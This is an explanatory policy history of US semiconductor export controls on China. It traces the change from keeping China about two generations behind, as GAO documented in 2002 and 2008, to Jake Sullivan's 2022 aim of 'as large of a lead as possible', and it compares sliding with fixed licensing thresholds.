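# The 2022 change in US chip policy from a limited lead over China to "as large of a lead as possible"

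## The speech of September 2022 and the background to it

On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Joe Biden, said that the United States had to change the aim of its export controls on certain key technologies. He said the government had previously used a "sliding scale" and thought it enough "to stay only a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors, but that this was "not the strategic environment we are in today". The United States, he said, had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies, including advanced memory and logic chips. Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips used to train artificial intelligence (AI) and of machines for making advanced chips.

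The passage is four sentences long in the White House's published text, which was prepared for delivery. Sullivan did not name China in those sentences, but near the end of the speech he described a competitor "determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership". His audience would have understood that he meant China. Four days earlier, his host, the Special Competitive Studies Project (2022), a policy group that grew out of a congressional commission on AI, had warned in a press release that the United States could lose its technology competition with China. Sullivan spoke at the group's summit in Washington. In a transcript from George Washington University (2022), the group's chief executive, Ylli Bajraktari, linked the summit to the release of its first report.

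If the goal is a lead of a couple of generations, an official reviewing a licence application can compare the product with the state of the art, meaning the most advanced technology in commercial production anywhere, and judge whether the sale would leave enough of a gap. If the goal is a lead "as large as possible", the official knows that a larger gap is better but not how large a gap is enough. The Trump administration has since had to face the question of what changes when a government stops naming a sufficient lead. In December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), President Donald Trump announced that the chip designer Nvidia could sell its second-best AI chip to China in exchange for a payment to the US government.

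In *Jake Sullivan*, a ChinaTalk podcast interview held after Sullivan had left office, Jordan Schneider called the sentence about the lead the closest thing to a "Sullivan Doctrine". Sullivan did not object to the label, but in reply he listed the reasons the policy had stopped well short of a complete cut-off, starting with the risk of Chinese retaliation.

### The passage within the speech

Sullivan built the speech on four pillars: investment in science and technology, training and recruitment of talent, protection of American technology, and alliances. Export controls were part of the third. He also named three families of technology as the most important for the coming decade, with computing first.

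A government can widen its lead by advancing faster or by holding a competitor back, and the new aim covers both. Under the first pillar, Sullivan spoke about moving the United States forward, chiefly through the CHIPS and Science Act, which Biden had just signed and which puts $52 billion into making and researching chips at home. The passage on export controls was about holding a competitor back. Someone who reads only the famous sentence can easily think it refers only to restricting China.

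Directly after that sentence, Sullivan turned to Russia. Earlier in 2022 the United States and its allies had placed technology restrictions on Russia that he called the most stringent ever imposed on a major economy, and he said they had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He concluded that export controls could go beyond prevention and become "a new strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries and wearing down their forces over time. He gave no evidence for the dishwasher claim. Russia is also a loose comparison for China, which had its own chip industry to fall back on. But the example's place in the speech shows that Sullivan was thinking of export controls as a weapon that could affect the battlefield, as well as a way to protect a commercial and military lead.

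In the rest of the third pillar, Sullivan listed export controls alongside similar measures. The day before, Biden had ordered the committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies to consider whether a deal would affect US leadership in technologies that matter to national security. The administration was also working on a way to review American investment abroad, and the CHIPS Act barred companies that took its subsidies from making certain investments in China. Sullivan then promised that industry could give its views and that the measures would be "tailored to our national security concerns", which is slightly at odds with seeking "as large of a lead as possible".

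Some of the thinking behind the speech was at least a year old. In a July 2021 speech, which the White House also published, Sullivan told a gathering on AI that the United States had held more than 35 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity in 1990, that this share had since shrunk by two-thirds, and that the country could no longer make chips at the leading edge. He said Americans had taken their advantages for granted. He wanted export controls ready for "intense technology competition", but did not yet mention a sliding scale or the size of any lead. Later, as a professor at Harvard, Sullivan (2026) wrote in *The Tech High Ground* that for decades American policy had assumed China to be running the same race "just a few steps behind". These statements are good evidence of how Sullivan saw the past, but his recollection is not enough to establish whether earlier officials actually followed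 a two-generation rule.

### Chips, generations and the companies involved

A chip is a small piece of silicon containing a very large number of transistors, which are electronic switches. Logic chips do calculations, and memory chips store data. The two main types of memory chip are DRAM, which holds what a computer is working on, and NAND, which keeps data when the power is off. An AI chip is a logic chip that does many calculations in parallel, and data centres use thousands of them together to train and run AI models. The amount of calculation available for that work is called compute.

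The best-known AI chip in 2022 was Nvidia's A100. SiliconANGLE (2022) reported that it came out in 2020 with more than 50 billion transistors and that Nvidia claimed it performed up to 20 times as well as the company's previous data-centre chip. Nvidia's figure is an upper bound, but it gives an idea of how much chips can improve in one generation, and so of how large an advantage a lead of "a couple of generations" might be.

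Sullivan did not specify which of two meanings of "generation" he had in mind. In manufacturing, a generation (or process node) is one step in the technique of making chips. The industry names each step by a size in nanometres, such as 14 or 7. The number is now more a label than a measurement, but a smaller one still means denser and newer chips. In design, a generation is one model in a company's product line, such as the H100, which succeeded the A100. The two often advance together, since designers usually move to a newer process for a new model. For memory chips, engineers instead grade DRAM by the spacing of its features and NAND by its number of stacked layers.

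Different companies, mostly in different countries, do each part of the work. Nvidia and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), both American, design AI chips but own no factories, so they send their designs to a manufacturer, mainly TSMC in Taiwan. The largest makers of memory are Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States. China's leading manufacturer of logic chips is SMIC, founded in 2000. All of these manufacturers buy their machines from a few specialists: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and ASML in the Netherlands, the only company that makes the machines for printing the finest patterns.

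A government that wants to deny a rival advanced chips can therefore block sales of the chips or of the machines that make them. It has reason to block both, because a rival denied only the chips could build its own factories, and one denied only the machines could buy chips from TSMC's customers. Jim Lewis, a technology specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, described the appeal of doing both in *Biden to hit China with broader curbs*, a Reuters report by Freifeld and Alper (2022). He said officials had found that chips were a "choke point" because China could make neither the most advanced chips nor the equipment, though he added that this "will change".

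### How a US export control works

About 95 percent of items exported from the United States need no licence, according to *U.S. Export Licenses*, the International Trade Administration's guide for companies. The exceptions that matter here are dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Congress gave the president authority over them in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the regulations. BIS makes decisions through a process that it chairs and that includes the departments of Defense, State and Energy (Congressional Research Service, 2020).

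An American company that wants to sell a data-centre chip to a customer in Shanghai must first look for the chip on the Commerce Control List. Each entry on the list has a code and a technical description, and it covers any item that meets the description, whatever the brand name. In October 2022, for instance, BIS created the code 3A090 for high-performance AI chips. Goods that fit no entry usually do not need an export licence.

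Whether the company then needs a licence depends on the item's technical characteristics, the destination, the end user and the end use, according to exporter guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The same chip may need a licence for export to China but not to Germany. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy, and a seller may need a licence to send them even ordinary goods. The first Trump administration relied mainly on this list in its dealings with Chinese technology companies, especially Huawei.

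If a company needs a licence, it applies to BIS, which decides under the review policy it has set for that rule. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application on its merits. Under a presumption of denial, they normally refuse, so the licence requirement is close to a ban. The policy can depend on ownership. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2022) told its clients that the October 2022 rules set a presumption of denial for Chinese buyers but allowed case-by-case review for plants in China whose owners were headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries.

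The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses the foreign direct product rule to control chips that never enter the United States, such as those TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships to Shanghai. The rule extends US export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS widened the rule in 2020 so that any company in the world needed its permission to make chips for Huawei with American tools. Because practically every advanced chip factory uses American machines, the United States can regulate the industry even though most of the factories are in other countries. Companies in allied countries must obey a foreign government's rule or risk losing their suppliers.

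A control list consists of technical descriptions, so BIS has to write down a number whatever the aim of the policy. Under a sliding scale, officials raise the number as the state of the art advances, and buyers in China get access to better chips every few years while remaining behind. Under a fixed threshold, officials leave the number where it is, and the permitted chips fall further behind each year. A change of aim like the one in Sullivan's sentence may therefore have little effect on the number BIS first publishes, but a large effect on whether officials later raise it.

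### From the first letters to the October rules

BIS had begun to act by letter well before Sullivan spoke. It uses an "is informed" letter to notify a company that it now needs a licence for particular goods. BIS can send one without the long process of writing a rule, but the letter binds only the company that receives it. *Trade Matters* (2022), a newsletter from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, described such letters as rare. Earlier in 2022 BIS had sent them to KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials, forbidding the companies to ship equipment without a licence to Chinese factories that made chips with processes below 14 nanometres. In July Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, told Congress that the bureau was reviewing its whole export policy towards China.

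Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act on 9 August. On 26 August the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China, including Hong Kong, and to Russia. Nvidia disclosed this in a filing to the US financial regulator, quoted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (2022). The company warned investors that it could lose up to $400 million in sales and had no assurance of receiving any licences. McGregor (2022) reported in *Fortune*'s *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* that AMD had to stop sending its best AI chip, the MI250, to China but could go on selling the older MI100. An analyst whom McGregor cited expected Chinese companies to turn to older generations of chips. The August restrictions therefore still let China buy chips behind the state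 of the art, as either a sliding scale or a fixed threshold would at first.

On 12 September, four days before the speech, Freifeld and Alper reported that the Commerce Department planned to turn the letters into general rules the following month. Their sources were anonymous, but the rules appeared in October and covered what the sources had described. Sullivan's speech therefore cannot have prompted the rules. It is better to see it as the public explanation of a policy the administration had already begun, given by the official whose job was to coordinate it.

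The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rules on 7 October 2022. The main one, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), was an "interim final rule", which could take effect before the public had commented on it. The new controls on chipmaking equipment applied the same day. Limits on Americans' help to advanced chip factories in China followed on 12 October, and the controls on AI chips and supercomputers on 21 October. Companies had until December to comment, so the formal opportunity that Sullivan had promised industry came after the controls were in force.

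Estevez and two colleagues explained the purpose of the controls in the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). They cited China's military modernisation, its surveillance of its own citizens and its ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030. None of them mentioned staying a number of generations ahead or keeping as large a lead as possible.

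## The sliding scale: keeping China about two generations behind

Under a sliding scale, a government lets a rival buy technology that was state of the art a fixed number of years earlier. With a four-year lag, a Chinese factory could buy the state of the art from 1997 in 2001, and from 1999 in 2003.

Chip manufacturing is a convenient example because engineers long measured its progress by one number, feature size, which is the size of the smallest components on a chip. Around 2000 they gave it in microns, or thousandths of a millimetre (0.13 micron is 130 nanometres). The fullest figures for the period are in GAO's *Export Controls* (April 2002). GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, investigates government programmes for Congress. The report counts each cut of about 28 percent in feature size as one generation, so 0.35, 0.25, 0.18 and 0.13 micron are four successive generations.

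In 1997 American companies were themselves working at 0.25 micron, so an official trying to keep China two generations behind would have refused to license a machine that made chips of that size. In 1999 the official would still have refused, because the state of the art was 0.18 micron and the machine was only one generation behind. By 2001 the state of the art was 0.13 micron, so the official would have approved the sale. A fixed threshold that ruled out the machine in 1997 would still have ruled it out in 2001.

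Being two generations behind is a real handicap. A component 0.13 micron across takes up just over a quarter of the area of one 0.25 micron across, so a state-of-the-art factory could fit nearly four times as many components on the same piece of silicon.

The table compares GAO's figures for the most advanced American and Chinese production with the level that a two-generation lag would have permitted. The third and fifth columns are calculated from GAO's 28 percent definition.

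| Year | United States (microns) | Two generations behind (microns) | China (microns) | China's gap in generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 1.00 | 1.9 | 5.00 | 4.9 |
| 1994–95 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 3.00 | 6.5 |
| 1997 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 3.5 |
| 1999 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 2.0 |
| 2001–02 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 1.0 |

GAO found that the gap had narrowed from between seven and ten years in 1986 to two years or less. Measured in generations, however, the gap first grew, then nearly closed between 1994 and 2001. For most of the period, a rule keeping China two generations behind would have restricted little, because China's best factories were well below the level it allowed. They reached that level in about 1999 and had passed it by about 2001.

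### GAO's investigation of 2002

Fred Thompson, the senior Republican on the Senate committee that oversees government operations, had asked GAO whether controls on chipmaking equipment were protecting the United States. Between February 2001 and January 2002, GAO investigators spoke to more than 170 people from universities, companies and governments. They toured factories in Shanghai and Tianjin, held panels with industry representatives in California, Taiwan and Beijing, and analysed the Commerce Department's licensing records.

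In March 2001, two senior officials told GAO that the government used export controls to keep China's chip industry at least two generations behind the commercial state of the art, a gap that GAO put at three to four years. One was the Commerce Department's under secretary for export administration, and the other ran the technology security directorate of a Defense Department agency. Both said nobody had written the practice down. The under secretary confirmed the account in January 2002, after leaving office, and so did the chairman of an industry advisory committee.

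The written export regulations of the time set a different test. Officials were to approve applications for China unless the goods would give its armed forces "direct and significant" help in controlling the air, hunting submarines, collecting intelligence, waging electronic warfare or operating far from home. The test concerned what China might do with a machine, and the regulations did not mention how far behind the state of the art the machine had to be.

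From fiscal year 1997 to fiscal year 2000, officials approved 64.6 percent of applications for chipmaking equipment and 78.3 percent of those for materials. They returned most of the rest without a decision, often because the applicant had not supplied information in time. The applications they refused made up only about half a percent of the nearly $1.6 billion total value. These rates do not establish whether officials followed a two-generation rule, because companies that knew of such a rule had little reason to submit applications they expected the government to refuse.

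Many of the approvals came with conditions, such as limits on the feature size of the chips a factory could make with the machine or on the customers it could sell them to. The limits on feature size mattered because engineers could adjust equipment to make smaller features than it was designed for. According to the manufacturing experts GAO consulted, China's newest factories had machines designed for features of 0.25 to 0.18 micron but could tune them to reach 0.18 to 0.13, though this produced more defective chips. However, American officials in China had not checked how any of this equipment was being used in five years. The Chinese government controlled the schedule of inspections, and more than 700 checks on exports of all kinds were waiting.

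In 2001 ETEC, a Californian manufacturer, had an order from SMIC for an ALTA 3000, a machine that draws the patterns from which factories print chips. It served production at 0.35 micron, three generations behind the state of the art, so a two-generation rule should have let it through easily. But the licence took so long that SMIC cancelled the order and bought a machine from Micronic of Sweden. The Commerce Department later approved the sale to SMIC of ETEC's more advanced ALTA 3500, for 0.25-micron production, which does fit a two-generation rule. By then ETEC had lost the first sale, and the delay had denied China nothing. Executives told GAO that without published criteria they could not predict what the government would decide.

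### The argument over whether it was policy

GAO sent a draft to the departments of Commerce, Defense and State, and all three disputed that the US aimed to keep China two generations behind. Donald Evans, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government "does not seek to use the export licensing process" to do so. The Defense Department asked GAO to delete a sentence saying the objective was undocumented, on the grounds that "the objective does not exist". The State Department said that licensing decisions disproved it, and pointed to equipment approved for a Motorola factory in Tianjin.

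The detailed comments attached to Evans's letter were less categorical. Commerce officials wrote that certain exports of chipmaking equipment to China "are limited to two generations behind state-of-the-art levels" because of national security or other concerns about a particular transaction. They added that the department had several times approved more sophisticated equipment for factories in China wholly owned by American companies. They also acknowledged that "some U.S. agency officials may believe" there was such a policy. GAO took these passages as confirmation and changed its text to distinguish the policy in the regulations from how officials applied them in practice.

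That distinction is probably right. Two officials responsible for the controls had described the practice, industry had noticed it, and the department that denied it had also explained when it applied. In testimony in January 2002, the president of the Semiconductor Industry Association called it a "policy objective" and complained that the United States was failing to meet it. But the denials had some basis. Officials used the rule of thumb in some cases and waived it for American-owned factories, so it did not bind anyone, and a company could not have appealed to it.

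The Motorola example is harder to judge than either side acknowledged. GAO replied that the factory's equipment was consistent with the practice because it worked at 0.25 micron, two generations behind the 0.13 micron of 2001. But 0.25 micron had been only one generation behind in 1999, so whether the licences fit the practice depends on when officials approved them. The exception for American-owned factories could also explain the approval, whatever the date.

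The Defense Department and GAO also disagreed about how far behind China was. Citing a press release from SMIC, the Defense Department said that the company was producing at 0.25 micron in 2001 and that China was therefore still closer to two generations behind than one. GAO answered that its own figure of 0.18 came from SMIC's managers. The figures differed partly because one described what a new factory could make and the other what it was already making. Estimates of the worldwide state of the art in 2001 also varied. An expert at the Naval Research Laboratory put it at 0.18 micron, while industry put it at 0.13. A two-generation lag would have allowed China 0.35 micron on the first estimate and 0.25 on the second, so two officials could apply the same unwritten rule to the same machine and reach opposite decisions.

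GAO complained that nobody had worked out why China should be kept two generations behind, rather than some other number. Since 1987, the Commerce Department had not completed a study of what foreign suppliers could sell, and neither it nor the Defense Department had assessed the combined effect of the exports on national security. The military case for any particular lag was also weak, because weapons use old chips. The processor in the F-22 fighter, which was then still in testing, had 0.8-micron features, at least four generations behind what GAO believed China could already make. Even if China had been held two generations behind in 2001, it could still have made chips with much smaller features than those in America's newest fighter.

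The three departments replied that GAO had found no evidence that the new factories were supplying the Chinese military. GAO agreed that no single machine would make a significant difference, but it worried about the combined effect of many. Defense experts it consulted thought that better factories would help China make components for future weapons, though they said China had trouble turning good components into working systems.

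### Why the scale did not hold

A seller can keep a buyer two generations behind only if nobody else will sell the buyer something newer. During the Cold War, members of CoCom, a committee of the United States and its allies, could export a listed item to the Soviet bloc or China only if every member agreed. In 1996 they replaced it with the Wassenaar Arrangement, which had 33 members by 2002, including Russia. Wassenaar members agree on lists of sensitive goods and exchange some information about them, but each decides for itself what to license and may sell what another has refused to sell.

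GAO found that the United States was the only member that regarded China's purchases of chipmaking equipment as a cause for concern. In May 1998, for example, the Commerce Department stopped Emcore, a New Jersey company, from selling a machine for making specialised chips to a research institute in Hebei, and Aixtron of Germany then sold the institute an equivalent. The Defense Department rightly pointed out that such cases have no "generation issue", because the machine made chips from materials other than silicon, which do not follow the same series of feature sizes. They are still good evidence that a US refusal did not keep the technology out of China.

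GAO also found that American companies, like their foreign competitors, had exported equipment that let Chinese factories come within two generations of the state of the art. Both the Wassenaar and American control lists required a licence for equipment that could make features of 0.5 micron or smaller, but American, European and Japanese authorities were all licensing machines at least two generations more advanced than that. The published threshold determined which sales needed a licence, while officials moved the actual limit through their decisions about whether to grant one.

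Foreign companies brought much of the technology to China themselves. Of the eight newest large factories there, five were joint ventures with foreign companies and three were entirely foreign-funded. The Chinese government offered investors free land and low taxes, and was planning for up to 20 more factories. A foreign government acting alone could therefore delay a purchase or determine which company made the sale, but it had little control over how far behind China stayed.

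The State Department made the best reply to this, arguing that without controls China would have obtained better equipment earlier and with fewer restrictions on its use. That is plausible even though the gap closed, because without controls it might have closed sooner. GAO declined to speculate about what would have happened without controls, and nobody had done the studies that could have shown it.

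Industry objected on commercial grounds. The association's president told Congress's commission on China that if controls did not stop China from buying, they only hampered American suppliers and "their ability to remain global leaders". This objection rests on the argument that a lead depends on revenue. Equipment makers fund the next generation of machines from sales of the present one, so losing a customer may mean less research at home and more at a foreign rival. In 2001 the argument had little force because the sums were small. Applied Materials, the world's largest equipment maker, earned about $147 million in China, or 2 percent of its revenue. But it expected that share to reach 20 percent over the following decade, and the argument would carry more weight as sales grew.

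### The follow-up of 2008

Six years later GAO returned to the subject for the House foreign affairs committee. Its *Export Controls* (2008) reported that the most advanced company in China could make chips with 65-nanometre features, while American companies were at 45 nanometres. China was thus still about one generation behind, or one to two years, even though the industry had moved forward by several generations in the meantime.

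Comparing China's best chipmaking with the world's best made China look more advanced than it was. Semiconductor Equipment and Materials International, the equipment makers' trade association, estimated in 2006 that 82 percent of China's production capacity was for chips four to seven generations old, and that only about 7 percent was within one generation of the state of the art. Factories in China also bought 97 percent of their equipment, by value, from abroad, and no company in China could supply lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns. Because China's most advanced production depended on a few factories using foreign machines, the country was easier to hold back than one would expect from the one-generation gap, provided that the countries supplying the machines agreed to do it.

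By then the American government was moving the other way. In June 2007 the Commerce Department had introduced the Validated End-User programme, which let approved factories in China receive listed equipment without individual licences. Officials looked at a company's ownership, its record and whether its customers were civilian. They could still cap the kind of chip it made, and they still wrote conditions into licences, including limits on feature size. But their main concern was now who was buying, and the age of the technology mattered less than it would have under a strict sliding scale.

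In December 2007, SMIC licensed IBM's 45-nanometre manufacturing technology to make chips for mobile phones and similar devices. American companies were producing that generation of chips in 2008. Licensing the technology did not mean SMIC could immediately produce at full output, but the deal is hard to reconcile with any general effort to keep China two generations behind.

The new programme was slow to start. The first five companies qualified in October 2007, three of them for chipmaking equipment or materials, and by June 2008 only one of the three had received anything under the programme. GAO recommended suspending the programme until China agreed to specific terms for inspections. The Commerce Department refused, arguing that a 2004 agreement with China already allowed inspections.

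The studies GAO had asked for in 2002 had still not been done. The Commerce Department had not formally assessed foreign supply, though GAO accepted that it was now gathering similar information from advisory committees, licence applications and public comments. The Defense Department had never produced its required annual assessment of the effect of technology transfers, and in July 2008 it dropped the annual requirement. The government therefore still had no analysis showing whether a one-generation gap was dangerous or a two-generation gap was safe.

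Estimates of the gap in the following decade vary. In *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024), a study from the Washington think tank ITIF, G. Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights recalled that Chinese companies had been two generations behind both ten and five years earlier. If he is right, China had lost some ground since 2008 and then stayed the same distance behind. But Hutcheson was describing an outcome, and a steady two-generation gap does not prove that American officials were aiming for one.

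### The same approach to computers

The government also controlled exports of finished computers, using a published performance threshold that it adjusted over time. Companies needed a licence to sell computers above the threshold to countries such as China, India and Russia. In January 2002 President George W. Bush raised it from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second).

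The increase to 190,000 was the seventh change to the threshold since 1993. Together, the changes had raised it nearly a thousandfold, according to *Export Controls*, GAO's August 2002 report on computers. That is about one doubling every ten months for eight years. Officials raised the threshold as powerful machines became more common, and Defense Department staff told GAO that they had chosen 190,000 because of the market and what the government believed it could control. Nobody had promised to keep China a given number of generations behind in computing, but the effect was a sliding scale, since each increase let buyers in China get, without a licence, machines that had needed one a year or two before.

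The main reason for the increase was that comparable computers were expected to be widely available soon. The administration told Congress that by early 2002 ten companies, five of them at least partly foreign, would be selling servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors and a performance close to 190,000 MTOPS. If a customer in Beijing could buy such a server from Japan or France, a US licence requirement would only move the sale to a foreign supplier. GAO contacted the ten companies and found that, as of May 2002, only the American firm Unisys was making the server. The prediction had come from the computer industry, and the Commerce Department had not commissioned its own study to check it. Yet the department had not accepted evidence from makers of chipmaking equipment that their foreign competitors were selling to China.

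Officials gave a second reason, which has held up better. A buyer who cannot get one powerful computer can link many weaker ones into a cluster, and licensing powerful machines does not prevent this. GAO itself had written in 2000 that clustering made the controls ineffective. In 2002 it instead stressed that home-made clusters were slower for some tasks and harder to run. It also pointed to a Defense Department analysis from October 2001, which had concluded that such clusters were no substitute for a single large machine. The State Department replied that clusters could do the vast majority of the work and that American nuclear weapons laboratories were adopting them.

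The third was competitiveness. Evans wrote that the new level would let American high-technology companies compete in the world market while protecting national security. There was little business to compete for at the time. In 2001 the Commerce Department had received only 16 applications to export computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and had approved 15, six of them for China. According to the Defense Department, Japan, the other leading exporter, had sold no such computers to China, India or Russia that year. But industry representatives had told officials that China was the long-term market that mattered.

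GAO and the State Department drew different conclusions from the military evidence. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 percent of the Defense Department's computing needs, and the Energy Department had concluded in 2001 that even 10,000 MTOPS would significantly help China's nuclear weapons designers. GAO concluded that the president was releasing machines of real military value, and that the administration had not made the assessment of the danger that the law required. The State Department thought GAO had missed the implication of its own 98 percent figure. If almost all military work ran on computers that anyone could buy, export controls could protect little. Both readings are reasonable, and they differ mainly over whether it is worth slowing a rival's work when it cannot be stopped.

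The United States controlled computer exports less strictly than the Wassenaar Arrangement, the formal agreement among its allies. Wassenaar's threshold was 28,000 MTOPS. Washington formally kept that threshold but exempted sales of computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS to countries such as China. Other members complained that it had acted alone, but most of them wanted to take computers off the list altogether, so a stricter American policy would have had little support.

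### Two generations as a declared goal

The two-generation gap became an open recommendation in 2021, in the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created to advise it and the president on keeping ahead in AI. The commissioners approved the report unanimously and submitted it on 1 March, as the commission announced in Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). They wrote in NSCAI's *The Final Report* that the United States was losing its edge in chips and had to act boldly "to stay at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries" and to rebuild its own chip manufacturing.

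The two-generation figure was the same as in 2002, but the goal had changed. The officials of 2001 had wanted to keep China's factories a set distance behind the world's best, wherever those were. The commissioners wanted the United States to be ahead, and for that it needed its own factories. When the report came out, Bob Work, the commission's co-chair and a former deputy secretary of defense, said the United States had a two-generation lead over China in advanced hardware but was "110 miles away" from being perhaps two generations behind, in remarks quoted by WestExec, a Washington consultancy. That is roughly the width of the strait between China and Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. Because the American lead depended on those factories, US export licensing could not protect it.

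NSCAI's *Technology Protection* summarises the commission's separate chapter on export controls. The commissioners called innovation the dominant part of any strategy for technological leadership. They also wanted the United States to use controls to slow the growth of a competitor's own industry, as well as to keep particular machines out of its hands. They therefore recommended that the United States work with the Netherlands and Japan towards a presumption of denial for the most advanced lithography machines. This dealt with the weakness that GAO had found in 2002, since the three countries were the main suppliers of advanced equipment and could agree more easily than the whole membership of Wassenaar.

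The commissioners' proposals could have put China much more than two generations behind. They covered both the newest lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and an older kind known as ArF immersion. Chipmakers had used immersion machines since the late 2000s to make many successive generations of chips, so a country that could buy neither kind, and had no immersion machines already, would be far more than two generations behind. A two-generation lead was therefore the least that the commissioners would accept. They did warn, however, that too much protection could "stifle innovation and harm overall U.S. competitiveness".

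Eighteen months later, at the summit of the commission's successor group, Sullivan dropped the two-generation goal.

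## What "as large of a lead as possible" means

Sullivan dropped the two-generation goal but did not say how the United States should get the larger lead he wanted. American companies could advance faster, or the government could hold China at a fixed level while everyone else moved on, or it could try to push China below the level it had already reached. "As possible" could mean whatever is technically possible, or only what is possible within the limits set by cost, law and allies. The White House's text of the speech contains some support for each of these very different policies.

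### Four readings of the sentence

Sullivan spent a large part of the speech on ways for the United States to advance faster. Besides the subsidies for chip factories, he pointed to the largest one-year percentage increase in federal funding of basic research in seventy years, which Congress had authorised but not yet paid for. He also wanted to make it easier for foreign scientists and engineers to move to the United States and stay. If these measures worked, they could widen the lead without any new restriction on China. But he introduced the passage about the lead with the words "On export controls", and export controls do not speed up American technological progress, so he cannot have meant only faster progress at home.

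Holding China at a fixed level fits the sentence better. Sullivan rejected a sliding scale, and the obvious alternative is a fixed one. He also wanted to revisit the "longstanding premise" of keeping "relative" advantages, and the quotation marks around "relative" are in the prepared text. Any lead is relative to somebody, so he probably used the word to mean an advantage that officials define by its distance from a moving state of the art. The technology consultant Paul Triolo, in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, calls the new aim an "absolute" lead. The word is Triolo's and is a little misleading, because a government can refuse to raise a limit and still allow the sale of everything below it.

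The evidence that Sullivan wanted to push China below its present level comes from his passage on Russia. An army that takes chips out of dishwashers has lost access to parts it used to get, so he was describing a country that had become weaker. But he called export controls "a new strategic asset" on the condition that governments apply them in a way that is "robust, durable, and comprehensive". He also spoke of "competitors" when discussing chips and "adversaries" when discussing Russia, and near the end he called China a competitor without naming it. The passage is good evidence that he thought export controls could reduce a country's existing strength, but weaker evidence that he wanted to do this to China.

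Sullivan later gave some reason to doubt the precedent. In January 2024, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of U.S.-China Relations*, he said that Chinese companies were helping Russia to rebuild its defence industry, although the United States had not seen China supply lethal aid. Sixteen months after the speech, the restrictions on Russia were still not comprehensive, because China, the world's largest manufacturing country, had not joined them. China would have more trouble finding an outside supplier of the most advanced chips, since the companies that make them are nearly all in the United States or friendly countries. But a ban on new sales does not by itself lower anyone's level. Factories and data centres keep the machines and chips they already have, so the level falls only as this equipment breaks or wears out and nobody will repair or replace it.

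The last reading, a lead only as large as cost, law and allies permit, rests on Sullivan's promises to consult industry and his pride in having worked closely with allies. He gave better evidence for it after leaving office, in the interview with Schneider. He cited the risk of retaliation, the administration's wish for a threshold separating technology that mattered to national security from ordinary commercial goods, and the need to win over allies, companies and a government whose members disagreed. As an example, he said the administration could have used the foreign direct product rule to stop allied companies from selling chipmaking equipment to China, but chose to negotiate with their governments. Sullivan accepted that China got more equipment as a result. A larger lead was therefore possible in the narrow technical sense, but the administration had decided it was not worth the harm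 to the alliances. Sullivan said he was not sure this had been the right decision.

The law may also set a limit. Triolo cites Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, for the view that export controls were not designed to maintain American technological dominance. If Wolf is right, the government needs a security reason for each restriction, and wanting a bigger lead is not enough.

"As large of a lead as possible" probably means that the United States should stop raising the level of chip technology it lets China reach, and keep that limit fixed for as long as it can bear the consequences.

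### A sliding limit and a fixed one

An example with invented figures shows how quickly a sliding limit and a fixed one diverge. Suppose the best AI chip in the world has a performance of 100 units, and performance doubles with each new generation, every two years. Two officials let China buy chips of up to 25 units, the state of the art two generations, or four years, ago. One official then raises the limit as the state of the art advances, and the other leaves it unchanged.

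| Year | State of the art (units) | Sliding limit (units) | Lag under sliding limit | Fixed threshold (units) | Lag under fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 25 | 4 years | 25 | 4 years |
| 2 | 200 | 50 | 4 years | 25 | 6 years |
| 4 | 400 | 100 | 4 years | 25 | 8 years |
| 6 | 800 | 200 | 4 years | 25 | 10 years |

Under the sliding limit, the best chip China may buy is always four years behind the best chip in the world. Under the fixed threshold, that lag grows by a year each year, and the world's best chip goes from four times as powerful as the best one China may buy to 32 times as powerful. Even under the sliding limit, the difference between the two chips grows from 75 units to 600, so the lead widens if officials measure it by subtraction but stays the same if they measure it in years or as a ratio.

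The example assumes that engineers keep improving chips. If they stopped, the permitted chips would keep getting older, but the performance gap would stay the same. The example also assumes that China cannot make better chips than it can buy. If Chinese factories were producing chips of 100 units by year 6, China would be six years behind instead of ten, and the threshold would no longer determine the gap.

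Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, has described the October 2022 controls in much the same way. In a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, he said that officials had thought it extremely important to be "as far ahead as possible" in AI, and that the controls "get more punishing over time". His reasoning concerned the number of chips as well as their quality. If each new AI system takes many more chips to train than the last, a country that cannot get them must work harder every year just to stay six months behind.

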